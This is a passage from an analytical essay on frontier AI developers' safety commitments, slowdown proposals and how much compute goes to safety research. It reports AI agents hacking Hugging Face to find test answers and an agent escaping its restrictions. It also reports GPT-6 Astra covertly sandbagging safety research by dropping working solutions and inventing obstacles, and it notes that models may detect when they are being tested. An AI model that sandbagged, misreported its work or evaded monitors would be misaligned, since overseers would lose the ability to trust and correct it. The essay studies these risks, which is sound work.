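The third version, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Time, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic now publishes safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts can review. Its separate Frontier Compliance Framework covers legal requirements,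 including those of SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. Calvin objects that this framework contains no binding rules on internal use.

Anthropic's reason for the change was that a pause by one developer would hand the lead to another. Memorandum, a newsletter, calls this reasoning coherent but adds that every participant in every arms race has used it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic's valuation had risen each time it loosened the policy. That timing fits the theory that money weakened its resolve, but it fits Anthropic's explanation equally well, because rivals' models also improved over the same period. Either way, Anthropic removed the promise when keeping it was becoming expensive, so forecasters should give little weight to a voluntary promise that only the developer who made it can enforce.

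OpenAI adopted a more explicit clause about rivals in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to change its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the change in requirements publicly, and check that this change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

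Such clauses make sense because a developer gains little by keeping a rule that no longer prevents the harm. But they can also spread the lowest standard through the industry. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 10% chance in a given year of lowering its safeguards for its own reasons, and would also lower them if another did. The chance that all three lower them that year is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger if the company follows them strictly. However, OpenAI decides whether they have been met, and may have to do so while losing customers to the rival.

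### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

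He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models provide plenty to study, and he argued that an extra year or two of safety research before AI becomes critically capable would greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, which is the only step Anthropic committed to. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law prevents such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

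Other leaders replied within days. The table draws on The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* and Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

| Person | What he supported | What he added |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | A slower pace, and evaluators with employee-like access at OpenAI | Companies need not wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law |
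| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Amodei's argument, in the words "Dario is right" | Developers could review one another's models before release |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay as the "right path forward" | A standards body could test models before release and coordinate a slowdown if necessary |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Independent auditors and work on ways to make the proposals effective | A few organisations should not control AI, and open models should thrive |

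Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Admitting evaluators would cost a developer less than any other part of the plan, because it can be done without delaying any product. Governments were less welcoming. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that US President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's president, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

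Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company said it wanted to slow the development of models that could fully automate AI research, which today's models cannot do. The distinction is reasonable, and nothing suggests that Anthropic had found a serious new danger in Opus 5.5. But releasing today's models on the usual schedule does nothing to slow the race, because their sales pay for the next ones.

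METR used data up to late October to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Work on most of these models had begun before the essay, so the estimate can't show whether the company slowed down afterwards.

### Whether the critics are right about motives

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that no company can be trusted to restrain its own industry, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf answers that supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties, which voluntary evaluators cannot do.

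OpenAI postponed its share sale, but its motive is disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* links the delay to growing safety risks, while Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI wanted to see how investors received Anthropic first. Either motive could explain the delay, so it is weak evidence of how much OpenAI would give up for safety.

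The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would protect established developers, because new companies could not afford to comply with the rules. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a financial reason not to upset Anthropic.

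These are good arguments about how to design the rules, but they don't show that Amodei is insincere or wrong about the danger. Limits that applied only to the largest training runs would not affect most new companies, and a government could choose and pay the evaluators. Amodei's later outline for legislation would make some of his proposals compulsory, which answers part of Karpf's objection if the penalties are large enough.

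Verifying a slowdown may be harder than motivating one. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites could count the missiles covered by arms-control treaties, but a data centre training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. It also notes a tension in asking the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China. Embedded evaluators could see what a data centre is doing, but only in countries and companies that admit them.

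### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down alone

Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals with looser safety rules, Yeni Şafak reports. It also described continuous, overlapping model releases as part of its business. More than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

That figure overstates how much revenue a developer would lose by slowing down alone. If Anthropic released nothing new for six months, some customers would keep using the older model and others would leave for a competitor. If all developers slowed down together, few customers would have a better model to switch to. The 80% therefore shows how quickly customers change models, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if the newer model didn't exist.

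Zvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also finds that the company's central plan is to have its models help build their successors, and that it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. Amodei's essay gave this same process as the first reason for slowing down. The positions are consistent if Anthropic would accept a common limit, but they leave the company with no plan for slowing down if nobody else agrees.

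Anthropic warned investors that its models might advance too quickly for adequate safety measures, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes that some abilities might be discovered only after release, and that the company might then have to withdraw a model at considerable expense. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a Wharton School professor, said the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety".

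A list of risks is weak evidence of what a company intends to do, because companies that sell shares must disclose what could go wrong and may face lawsuits over what they leave out. Anthropic's legal structure is slightly better evidence. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

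Public shareholders therefore can't vote to force an early release, and the founders could legally accept lower profits for safety. But the duty to balance these interests doesn't specify how much profit to give up. Shareholders can also sell, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for chips. That would create much the same pressure to release early.

### Whether commercial success buys influence

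Anthropic's main defence of its strategy is that a successful company can raise safety standards elsewhere, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he said he hoped Anthropic's growing size would help it influence the industry. For example, he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

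The fastest example is OpenAI's promise to admit independent evaluators, which Altman made on the day Amodei published his essay. The White House accord that month recommended similar steps. Anthropic's size probably helped get others to listen, but OpenAI had its own reasons to reassure people, since its agents had just hacked another company.

Earlier events suggest that a developer can have influence without leading the market. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced comparable frameworks within about eight months. Anthropic's revenue was then tiny compared with OpenAI's, but its model was good enough for rivals to take the company seriously. This supports a weaker version of the argument, that a developer needs to be near the front but perhaps not in first place. Amodei accepts that his approach works to some extent for a company that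 isn't leading, though less well.

He also acknowledges that a company at the front speeds up everyone else. If Anthropic's success brought dangerous AI forward by six months, the safety practices it spreads would have to reduce the risk by more than six extra months of preparation would have to make the world safer overall. Nobody has measured either effect, so the claim that Anthropic's success has made the world safer remains a judgement about what would have happened without it.

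A company's influence can also serve its commercial interests. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, at a time when regulation was unpopular. Calvin points to a draft bill that Anthropic later shared with Congress. It would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in his view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled some items on Calvin's list better, but that its costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed them. Those decisions included strict filters on biology questions, which also block some legitimate researchers and give competitors a selling point.

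These filters may be better evidence than the public statements, because Anthropic pays for them every day and not all competitors have copied them. The filters also show the limits of a race to the top. If customers prefer the more permissive product, competition lowers standards unless a law or the fear of an accident prevents this.

### What the cases show and how selection limits them

In these cases, developers held back models for weeks or months, then sold either the same model with stronger safeguards or a later version. None permanently gave up a profitable line of work. Forecasters should therefore allow for a delay of perhaps one to four months when a developer finds a serious fault in a model with a dangerous capability, but should not assume that the capability will stay off the market. Developers were also more willing to delay one product than to keep a promise that might have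 made them stop while others continued.

Developers acted hastily in 2023 and 2025 and showed restraint in 2026, but that doesn't prove that earning more made them more careful. Microsoft and Google were already among the richest companies in the world when they rushed out their chatbots. By 2026, models could do far more damage, agents built on them had broken into real organisations' systems, and politicians were paying attention. Any of these changes could have made developers more cautious even if their revenue hadn't grown.

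These are also only the cases that became public, which can badly distort the picture. Outsiders tend to hear about a hasty release when something goes wrong, and about restraint when the company announces it. Suppose developers found serious faults in 40 models, released 30 anyway and held back 10. If outsiders learned of a tenth of the releases and half of the models held back, they would know of three releases and five models held back. Developers would seem to hold back 63% of faulty models, when the true figure was 25%.

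The distortion could instead make developers look more reckless than they were. A developer that abandons a faulty model, or spends an extra month fixing it, may never say so, while journalists investigate a release that hurts people. If developers released 30 models hastily and held back 10, and outsiders learned of half the hasty releases but only a tenth of the models held back, they would know of 15 hasty releases and one model held back, when the true ratio was three to one.

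Unless we know how many faulty models developers find, we can't calculate what share they release. Embedded evaluators could record each serious fault before the developer decides what to do, along with the expected cost of delay and the final decision. The record would be useful only if the evaluators published the totals even when the developer didn't want them to.

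## Estimating what early value does for safety research

Early revenue has made developers' research budgets much larger. Whether safety research gains as much as other research depends on what happens to the safety share, the fraction of those budgets that goes to safety.

### How Anthropic measured its safety share

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research compute went to safety work. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that the share was about 6% during a sample week in July, and 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called both numbers conservative, because compute that advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability work.

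That rule matters because much research serves both safety and commercial purposes. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more closely makes it safer and easier to sell. If 10% of Anthropic's research compute served both purposes equally, counting half of it as safety research would raise the safety share from 6% to 11%.

The two figures also limit how much compute the AI-run research could have used. If it had used half of the total, with 12% of that going to safety, it would account for the whole 6%, leaving nothing for safety research run by people. If it used a quarter, 4% of the rest went to safety. The rest probably includes large training runs to improve capability, which may explain why its safety share is lower.

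The safety share of research compute also depends on what counts as safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers regularly disclose how they use their chips. In its example, capability research takes 64% of a developer's compute, research with minimal effect on capability takes 4%, and classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse take another 4%. Safety research is then at most 4/68 of research compute, or about 6%. Counting the classifiers as safety research would raise that limit to 8/72, or 11%.

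An agreement to limit capability research would give developers a reason to relabel it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary of capability research is too fuzzy for exact classification. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a developer tried to mislead them. If Dean and Larsen mean 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the entire 4% in their example.

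Outsiders have also tried counting publications. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 items from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 from Google DeepMind. The safety share of Anthropic's posts had fallen over time, while OpenAI's had risen. But commenters pointed out that Finke had missed a separate Anthropic website for alignment research, and that developers seldom publish the work that makes their best models more capable. Publication counts are therefore a better guide to what a developer is willing to share than to how it divides its budget.

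### A rough estimate in dollars

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If safety research's July share applied to all of that spending, it received about $356 million over the six months. That is 4% of the company's total compute spending and about 2% of its revenue.

The table shows how the estimate changes with the assumptions.

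| Assumption | Safety compute in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety took 6% of the full $5.93 billion | $356 million |
| A fifth of the $5.93 billion went on internal use unrelated to research | $285 million |
| July was an unusual week, and the normal share was 4% | $237 million |
| 10% of the compute served both purposes, and half of it counts as safety | $652 million |

The true figure could fall outside this range, because more than one of these assumptions may be wrong. The estimate also leaves out salaries. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. If the company had 200 safety researchers who each cost $1 million a year, they would add $100 million over six months.

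Spending has probably risen since. Anthropic's compute bill reached about $10 billion in the third quarter. If two-thirds of that again went to research and internal use, a 6% share would come to $400 million in three months, more than in the entire first half. Some of the increase would come from the high prices Anthropic paid for short contracts.

Investors have no official number to check this against, because Anthropic's draft prospectus gives no figure for safety spending. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the prospectus calls safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, and says the company must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety.

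### How the share can fall while spending holds steady

Anthropic's research compute grew about fivefold in a year, from $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025. If safety spending had stayed the same, its share of the total would have fallen to a fifth of its earlier level. Anthropic hasn't published a comparable share for 2025, so the table works backwards from several possible shares to the $356 million estimate.

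| Safety share in early 2025 | Safety compute then | Growth to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $36 million | 10-fold |
| 6% | $72 million | 5-fold |
| 12% | $144 million | 2.5-fold |
| 30% | $360 million | None |

Safety spending would therefore have grown to two and a half times its earlier level even if its share fell from 12% to 6%. A forecaster would need the dollar figures to see that Anthropic had not cut safety spending, and the shares to see that capability research had grown more than twice as fast.

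Whether the dollar amount or the share going to safety matters more depends on the problem. Finding out whether a model can help someone make a weapon takes roughly a fixed set of tests for each model, so the dollar amount matters more. Monitoring AI agents takes more compute as the number of agents grows, so a constant sum would cover less and less of their work. For research that has to succeed before a more capable model arrives, the share matters more, because it compares the effort going into safety with the effort going into building that model.

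In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and others called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's research and internal-use compute would have been about $2 billion in the first half of 2026, more than five times the estimate above.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise about the safety share in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led a new team set up to do the work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised amount.

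Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the safety team's share of compute could have shrunk, because the promise covered only 20% of the compute "secured to date". Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. If "secured to date" meant the 2023 figure, the team would have had 20,000 chips, or 1.2% of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025. If the phrase also included chips OpenAI had ordered but not received, and those brought the total to 300,000, the promised 60,000 would still have been only 3.5%.

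A promise of 20% of the compute OpenAI later acquired would have amounted to 340,000 chips by the end of 2025. Keeping it would also have cost far more, because customers wanted those chips. Forecasters should therefore check whether a pledge refers to present or future compute before comparing it with another developer's share.

### Company budgets

Early value can fund safety research through the developer's budget, donations by people whom AI has made rich, and customers who pay for dependable products. Researchers funded by the developer get the most direct access to new models, but the chips they use could instead serve customers or improve capability.

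*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers whether more compute for safety research should come from capability research or from customers. At the start of Gan's model, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute. Moving 5 percentage points from capability research to safety would double the safety share and slow capability research by about 5%, since √(45/50) is about 0.95. Taking the 5 points from customers instead wouldn't delay any AI model, but customers would lose 11% of their compute.

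Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs the risk at the current level and delays better services for customers. In the main version of the model, it is better to take compute for safety research from capability research than from customers if customers will use less than 63.5% of the compute once the most advanced AI is finished. Above that share, customers would lose so much from the delay that they do better to give up some compute now.

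Gan also applies the model to Anthropic's accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, that share is high enough to make capability research a better source of compute than customer service, even if customers could later use all the compute that the research frees. Taking 5 percentage points from the 73% would slow research by less than 4%, while taking them from the customers' 27% would cut service by almost a fifth. But the 73% includes free access and internal use, so it overstates the share that goes to research.

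A developer's own accounts support the same conclusion when customers are waiting for capacity. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $6.84 in sales for each dollar of compute that served paying customers. Doubling safety research by taking $356 million of compute from those customers would have cost about $2.4 billion in sales. Taking it from capability research instead would have slowed that research by about 3%, on Gan's assumption. Early revenue can fund a larger safety budget, but it also increases the sales a developer loses by moving chips from customers to safety research.

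In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating coding to surpassing the best experts. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services from that period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. These percentages depend on assumptions about danger that nobody has measured. The model's result on timing depends less on those assumptions. It implies that most of the extra safety compute should come early, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk.

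### Donations from AI fortunes

A developer's rising value can pay for safety research outside the company. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. At a valuation of $2 trillion, that stock is worth $100 billion. If the fund spent 5% of that each year and gave a tenth of the money to AI safety, it would provide $500 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic's own safety compute costs roughly $700 million a year at the early 2026 rate.

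Donors can pay for work that no developer would choose, such as research on laws that would restrict developers. But a grant doesn't give an outside researcher access to an unreleased model, and it takes time to find and train people who can use the money well. At $500,000 each, $500 million would employ 1,000 researchers.

The value of a fund's shares also rises and falls with the company. If Anthropic's share price halved, the same rules would provide only $250 million a year, and the fund would have to cut its grants just when Anthropic might be cutting its own budget. A fund that keeps its shares also loses money if the research it supports leads to costly regulation of Anthropic. It can reduce both problems by selling shares early and investing the proceeds elsewhere.

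### Customers who pay for reliability

Businesses have good reason to pay for agents that stay within their instructions, but they care about safety only insofar as it prevents their own losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that markets deter accidents that hurt the customer better than accidents that hurt everyone else. Trout recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes, which could benefit his employer, a company that insures AI risks.

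A developer's limited assets weaken its incentive to prevent the worst accidents. A developer worth $2 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could lose at most $2 trillion, so it has too little reason to spend money on preventing damage beyond that amount.

Trout also argues that developers invest too little in safety research because they pay for it upfront and competitors can copy the results. Suppose a new method costs $50 million to develop and would save each of five developers $40 million in accidents. The method is worth $200 million to the industry, but no single developer will spend $50 million to save $40 million. The five could split the cost at $10 million each if none holds out in the hope of getting the method free.

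A developer that uses its own agents internally has its own reason to make them reliable, because it bears the damage when they misbehave on its systems. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform. Soni reports that a monitor screened every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. At more than a billion decisions that month, that rate amounts to over 21,000 blocked actions. Business Today adds that a second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people.

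A developer would want such monitoring even if it didn't care about the wider dangers of AI. The record of blocked actions can also help safety researchers, who would otherwise have to invent examples of misbehaviour. But a monitor designed to protect the developer's own systems may not catch an agent harming someone else.

### Whether outside funding changes the total

Some people who advise safety funders argue that outside money often adds little. They reason that a developer funds safety work until another dollar spent on it would bring in no more profit than another dollar spent on capability work. If a donor then pays for the same sort of safety work, the developer needs to fund less of it and can move money to capability work.

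A simple model illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose a developer has a research budget of $100 million and finds it most profitable for safety to make up 6% of all the research available to it, so it spends $6 million on safety. A donor then pays for $5 million of safety work that the developer can use as well as its own. The research available to the developer now totals $105 million, and 6% of that is $6.3 million. The developer cuts its own safety spending to $1.3 million, so the $5 million donation adds only $0.3 million to safety research and $4.7 million to capability research.

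| Part of the donation that pays for work the developer would never buy | Addition to safety research from $5 million |
|---|---|
| None | $0.3 million |
| Half | $2.65 million |
| All | $5 million |

The donor can also overcome the effect by spending more. Once donations for the first kind of work pass about $6.4 million, the developer has none of its own spending on that work left to cut, so each further dollar donated raises total spending on it by a full dollar.

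Real developers probably respond less than this. Anthropic describes the returns on safety work as unclear, so it can't balance them precisely against the returns on capability. Researchers outside the company use different models and study different questions, which makes their work a poor replacement for an internal team's. Anthropic also loses customers every day because of its strict filters on biology questions, which suggests that it spends somewhat more on safety than profit alone would justify.

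The argument explains changes in spending better. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident angered governments and worried customers, which made unsafe agents more expensive for developers. In September, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after another agent escaped its restrictions. A company that cared only about profit might have done the same once such incidents had become so costly.

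As sales grow, the most profitable amount of safety work should grow too, though perhaps more slowly. In Tsoy's model of businesses that buy AI systems, for example, the amount of safety data these businesses want rises with the square root of the market's size. If safety spending followed that rule, it would grow 2.2-fold while sales and research both grew fivefold. A 6% safety share would then fall to about 2.7%, even though the developer was responding sensibly to its customers.

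### Safety work that has no buyer

Customers pay for models that appear to do what they want. Most would be satisfied with a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being watched, so they have little reason to pay for research that could expose this behavior. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic told investors that its models' possible awareness of being tested places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety."

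This is a good reply to the claim that the market will pay for all necessary safety research, but it supports the advice to funders. Someone with $5 million to give should avoid projects that a developer is likely to start within a few months, such as making coding agents follow instructions. They should instead fund research on detecting deceptive models or verifying an international agreement, because developers are less likely to cut their own work in response.

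Which safety research has commercial value changes as markets develop. Few customers wanted to know whether a chatbot could detect that it was being tested, but a bank that lets agents move money may pay to find out whether they can. A funder should therefore review its grants every year or so and stop funding a field once developers have a commercial reason to support it.

A more extreme position is that developers' safety work could make catastrophe more likely. A commenter on Finke's analysis argued that none of the companies was doing anything that could prevent human extinction, and that governments would be easier to persuade to shut the companies down if they had no safety teams. Others argue that safety teams prevent small, visible accidents that might serve as warnings and lead governments to act before a much larger accident.

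Events in 2026 give this argument limited support. The Hugging Face attack did much to persuade leading developers to discuss a slowdown, but Donald Trump still rejected the idea. People who allow a preventable accident accept certain harm for a political response that may never come or may be badly designed. The argument also fails for accidents large enough to be irreversible, and nobody knows in advance which accidents those will be. Preventing the harm and publishing what nearly happened is a better way to preserve the warnings.

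### Whether useful models do safety research themselves

If AI can do safety research, early value provides labour as well as money. In April 2026, Anthropic tried using AI for such research on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems whose work they can't fully judge. Researchers imitate that situation by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one, then measure how much of the stronger model's ability the training brings out.

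The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on the correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70% using only the weak model's answers has recovered half of the 20-point gap.

Anthropic gave the problem to nine agents, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their results in a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents recovered 97% of the gap after a total of 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. In the example above, the agents' method would bring the strong model to 79.4%, compared with 64.6% for the researchers' method.

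The agents cost more in total than the people but less relative to how much of the gap they recovered. Two people working 40 hours each at $150 an hour cost $12,000, excluding compute. The agents cost 50% more and recovered about four times as much of the gap, though they also worked ten times as many hours. The two people might have caught up if they had continued for another nine weeks, but their total cost would have been $120,000, nearly seven times the agents'.

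The more serious limitation is that the experiment suited AI unusually well. People had chosen the problem, and a computer could calculate the score after every attempt, so the agents could try many ideas and keep those that worked. This scoring was possible only because the researchers already had the correct answers, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment imitates. The result is strong evidence that agents can improve a method when someone can measure progress, but much weaker evidence that they can tell whether a very capable model is safe.

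Under the break-even rule, the AI in the small research project considered earlier had to succeed 67% of the time if a missed error cost $50,000. If a developer relied on the project to decide whether to release a model, and a missed error cost $1 million, the threshold would rise to 97%. AI should therefore be useful sooner for generating ideas and running experiments than for making the final release decision.

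Checking published results is another promising use. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a paper and tries to reproduce its findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a result can catch mistakes before other researchers build on them, but it doesn't establish that the experiment addressed the right question.

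AI could also do work that has no buyer. One proposal in the discussion of *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in AI safety would involve, is to use vast amounts of AI labour to make international agreements cheaper to enforce, for example by improving satellite tracking of data centres.

### A model that did worse on safety research

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports a different problem with AI labour. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capability research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the tasks described as safety research and about 16% in those described as capability research. It gave no sign that it was doing less. Staff had already noticed it dropping working solutions and making up obstacles.

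On these figures, the same spending on AI labour buys five-eighths as much safety research as capability research. METR's estimates imply that AI had multiplied the pace of Anthropic's progress by about 1.7. If AI sped up capability research by that much and gave safety research five-eighths of the boost, safety research would be about 1.4 times as fast as before, and would fall further behind even if both budgets grew at the same rate. This calculation combines results from two companies, so it only illustrates how the gap could matter.

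The secrecy may do more damage than the lost work, because a researcher who sees an agent fail may conclude that a promising method doesn't work and abandon it. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so the usual checks would not have corrected that mistake. A developer can check for this by giving agents the same task under both descriptions, though repeating every task would double the cost.

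An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost no gap, so the finding doesn't show that capable models generally oppose safety research. GPT-6 Astra's weaker work coincided with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, so it can't be sure that the next model won't have the same gap.

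At Anthropic, safety's share of compute is 12% for AI-run research, against 6% overall. This does not establish that AI labour favours safety, because compute measures how much work the agents attempted. If they did the safety work badly and nobody noticed, the share would stay the same while the amount of useful research shrank.

### The case for early, gradual deployment

Early value might also help safety research by giving researchers better systems to study, as Anthropic has argued since its *Core Views on AI Safety*. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives a fuller version of this argument, which it attributes to OpenAI and does not fully endorse. On this view, a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one, partly because existing models can help make the next ones safe, and a slow takeoff is more likely if it starts early. Early on, fewer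 developers are competing, so agreements are easier, and there are fewer unused chips that someone could suddenly put to work.

The argument depends on a month of safety research during takeoff being worth more than a month before it. A commenter on the essay guessed that delaying AI development for six months now would lose about three months later, because researchers would have made less progress in the meantime and developers would catch up faster. On that guess, the delay is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months now. Another commenter put the ratio at ten, which means a six-month delay would gain six months of present research and lose the equivalent of 30.

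Both numbers are guesses, and developers may not be able to choose the speed of takeoff. One critic of the essay said the speed depends mainly on the technology. He imagined two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast whatever anyone does, and early development lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. In the second, early development raises that chance from 5% to 50%. The average chance is 25% with early development and 3% without it, so he preferred early development.

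The result comes almost entirely from the assumed jump from 5% to 50%. If early development instead lowered the chance from 10% to zero in the first world and raised it from 50% to 55% in the second, the averages would be 27.5% with early development and 30% without. People who agree about the logic can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how hard the safety problem is.

Some of the essay's assumptions now look weaker. It expressed hope that leading developers would coordinate once models were clearly dangerous. In 2026 several of those developers' leaders endorsed a slower pace, but none agreed to a specific limit. The essay also noted that the leading developers were all Western. Chinese developers are now close enough behind that an agreement among Western companies would leave out serious competitors.

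Using existing models to make their successors safe has more support, since AI already does a growing share of research. The plan assumes that people can judge safety research more easily than they can do it. A commenter objected that this will stop being true once AI is much smarter than its judges. GPT-6 Astra concealed poor work on tasks that people could still grade, which is a reason to worry sooner.

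A developer's safety researchers can study a new model without the developer selling it. Release adds evidence from millions of users and lets outsiders study the model. It also brings in money, which pays for more powerful models. In the discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter accepted that a developer may need to release models to pay for its research, but saw the combined result as an accelerating race between companies that both claimed to care about safety.

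Whether the extra money makes up for the lost time depends on how long safety research takes to become useful. Suppose that without much early revenue, developers spend $100 million a year on safety for the ten years before advanced AI arrives, or $1 billion in total. With early revenue, advanced AI arrives in five years, but safety spending starts at $100 million and doubles each year, reaching $3.1 billion in total. The faster path seems much better for safety research.

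If research takes two years to affect how developers build models, however, the last two years of spending come too late. The slower path then has $800 million of useful research and the faster path $700 million, because the faster path spends more than three-quarters of its money in the final two years. Better models to study could still close the gap, since each dollar on the faster path would need to achieve only about 14% more to make the two equal. AI that shortened the delay from two years to one would raise useful spending to $1.5 billion on the faster path, compared with $900 million on the slower one.
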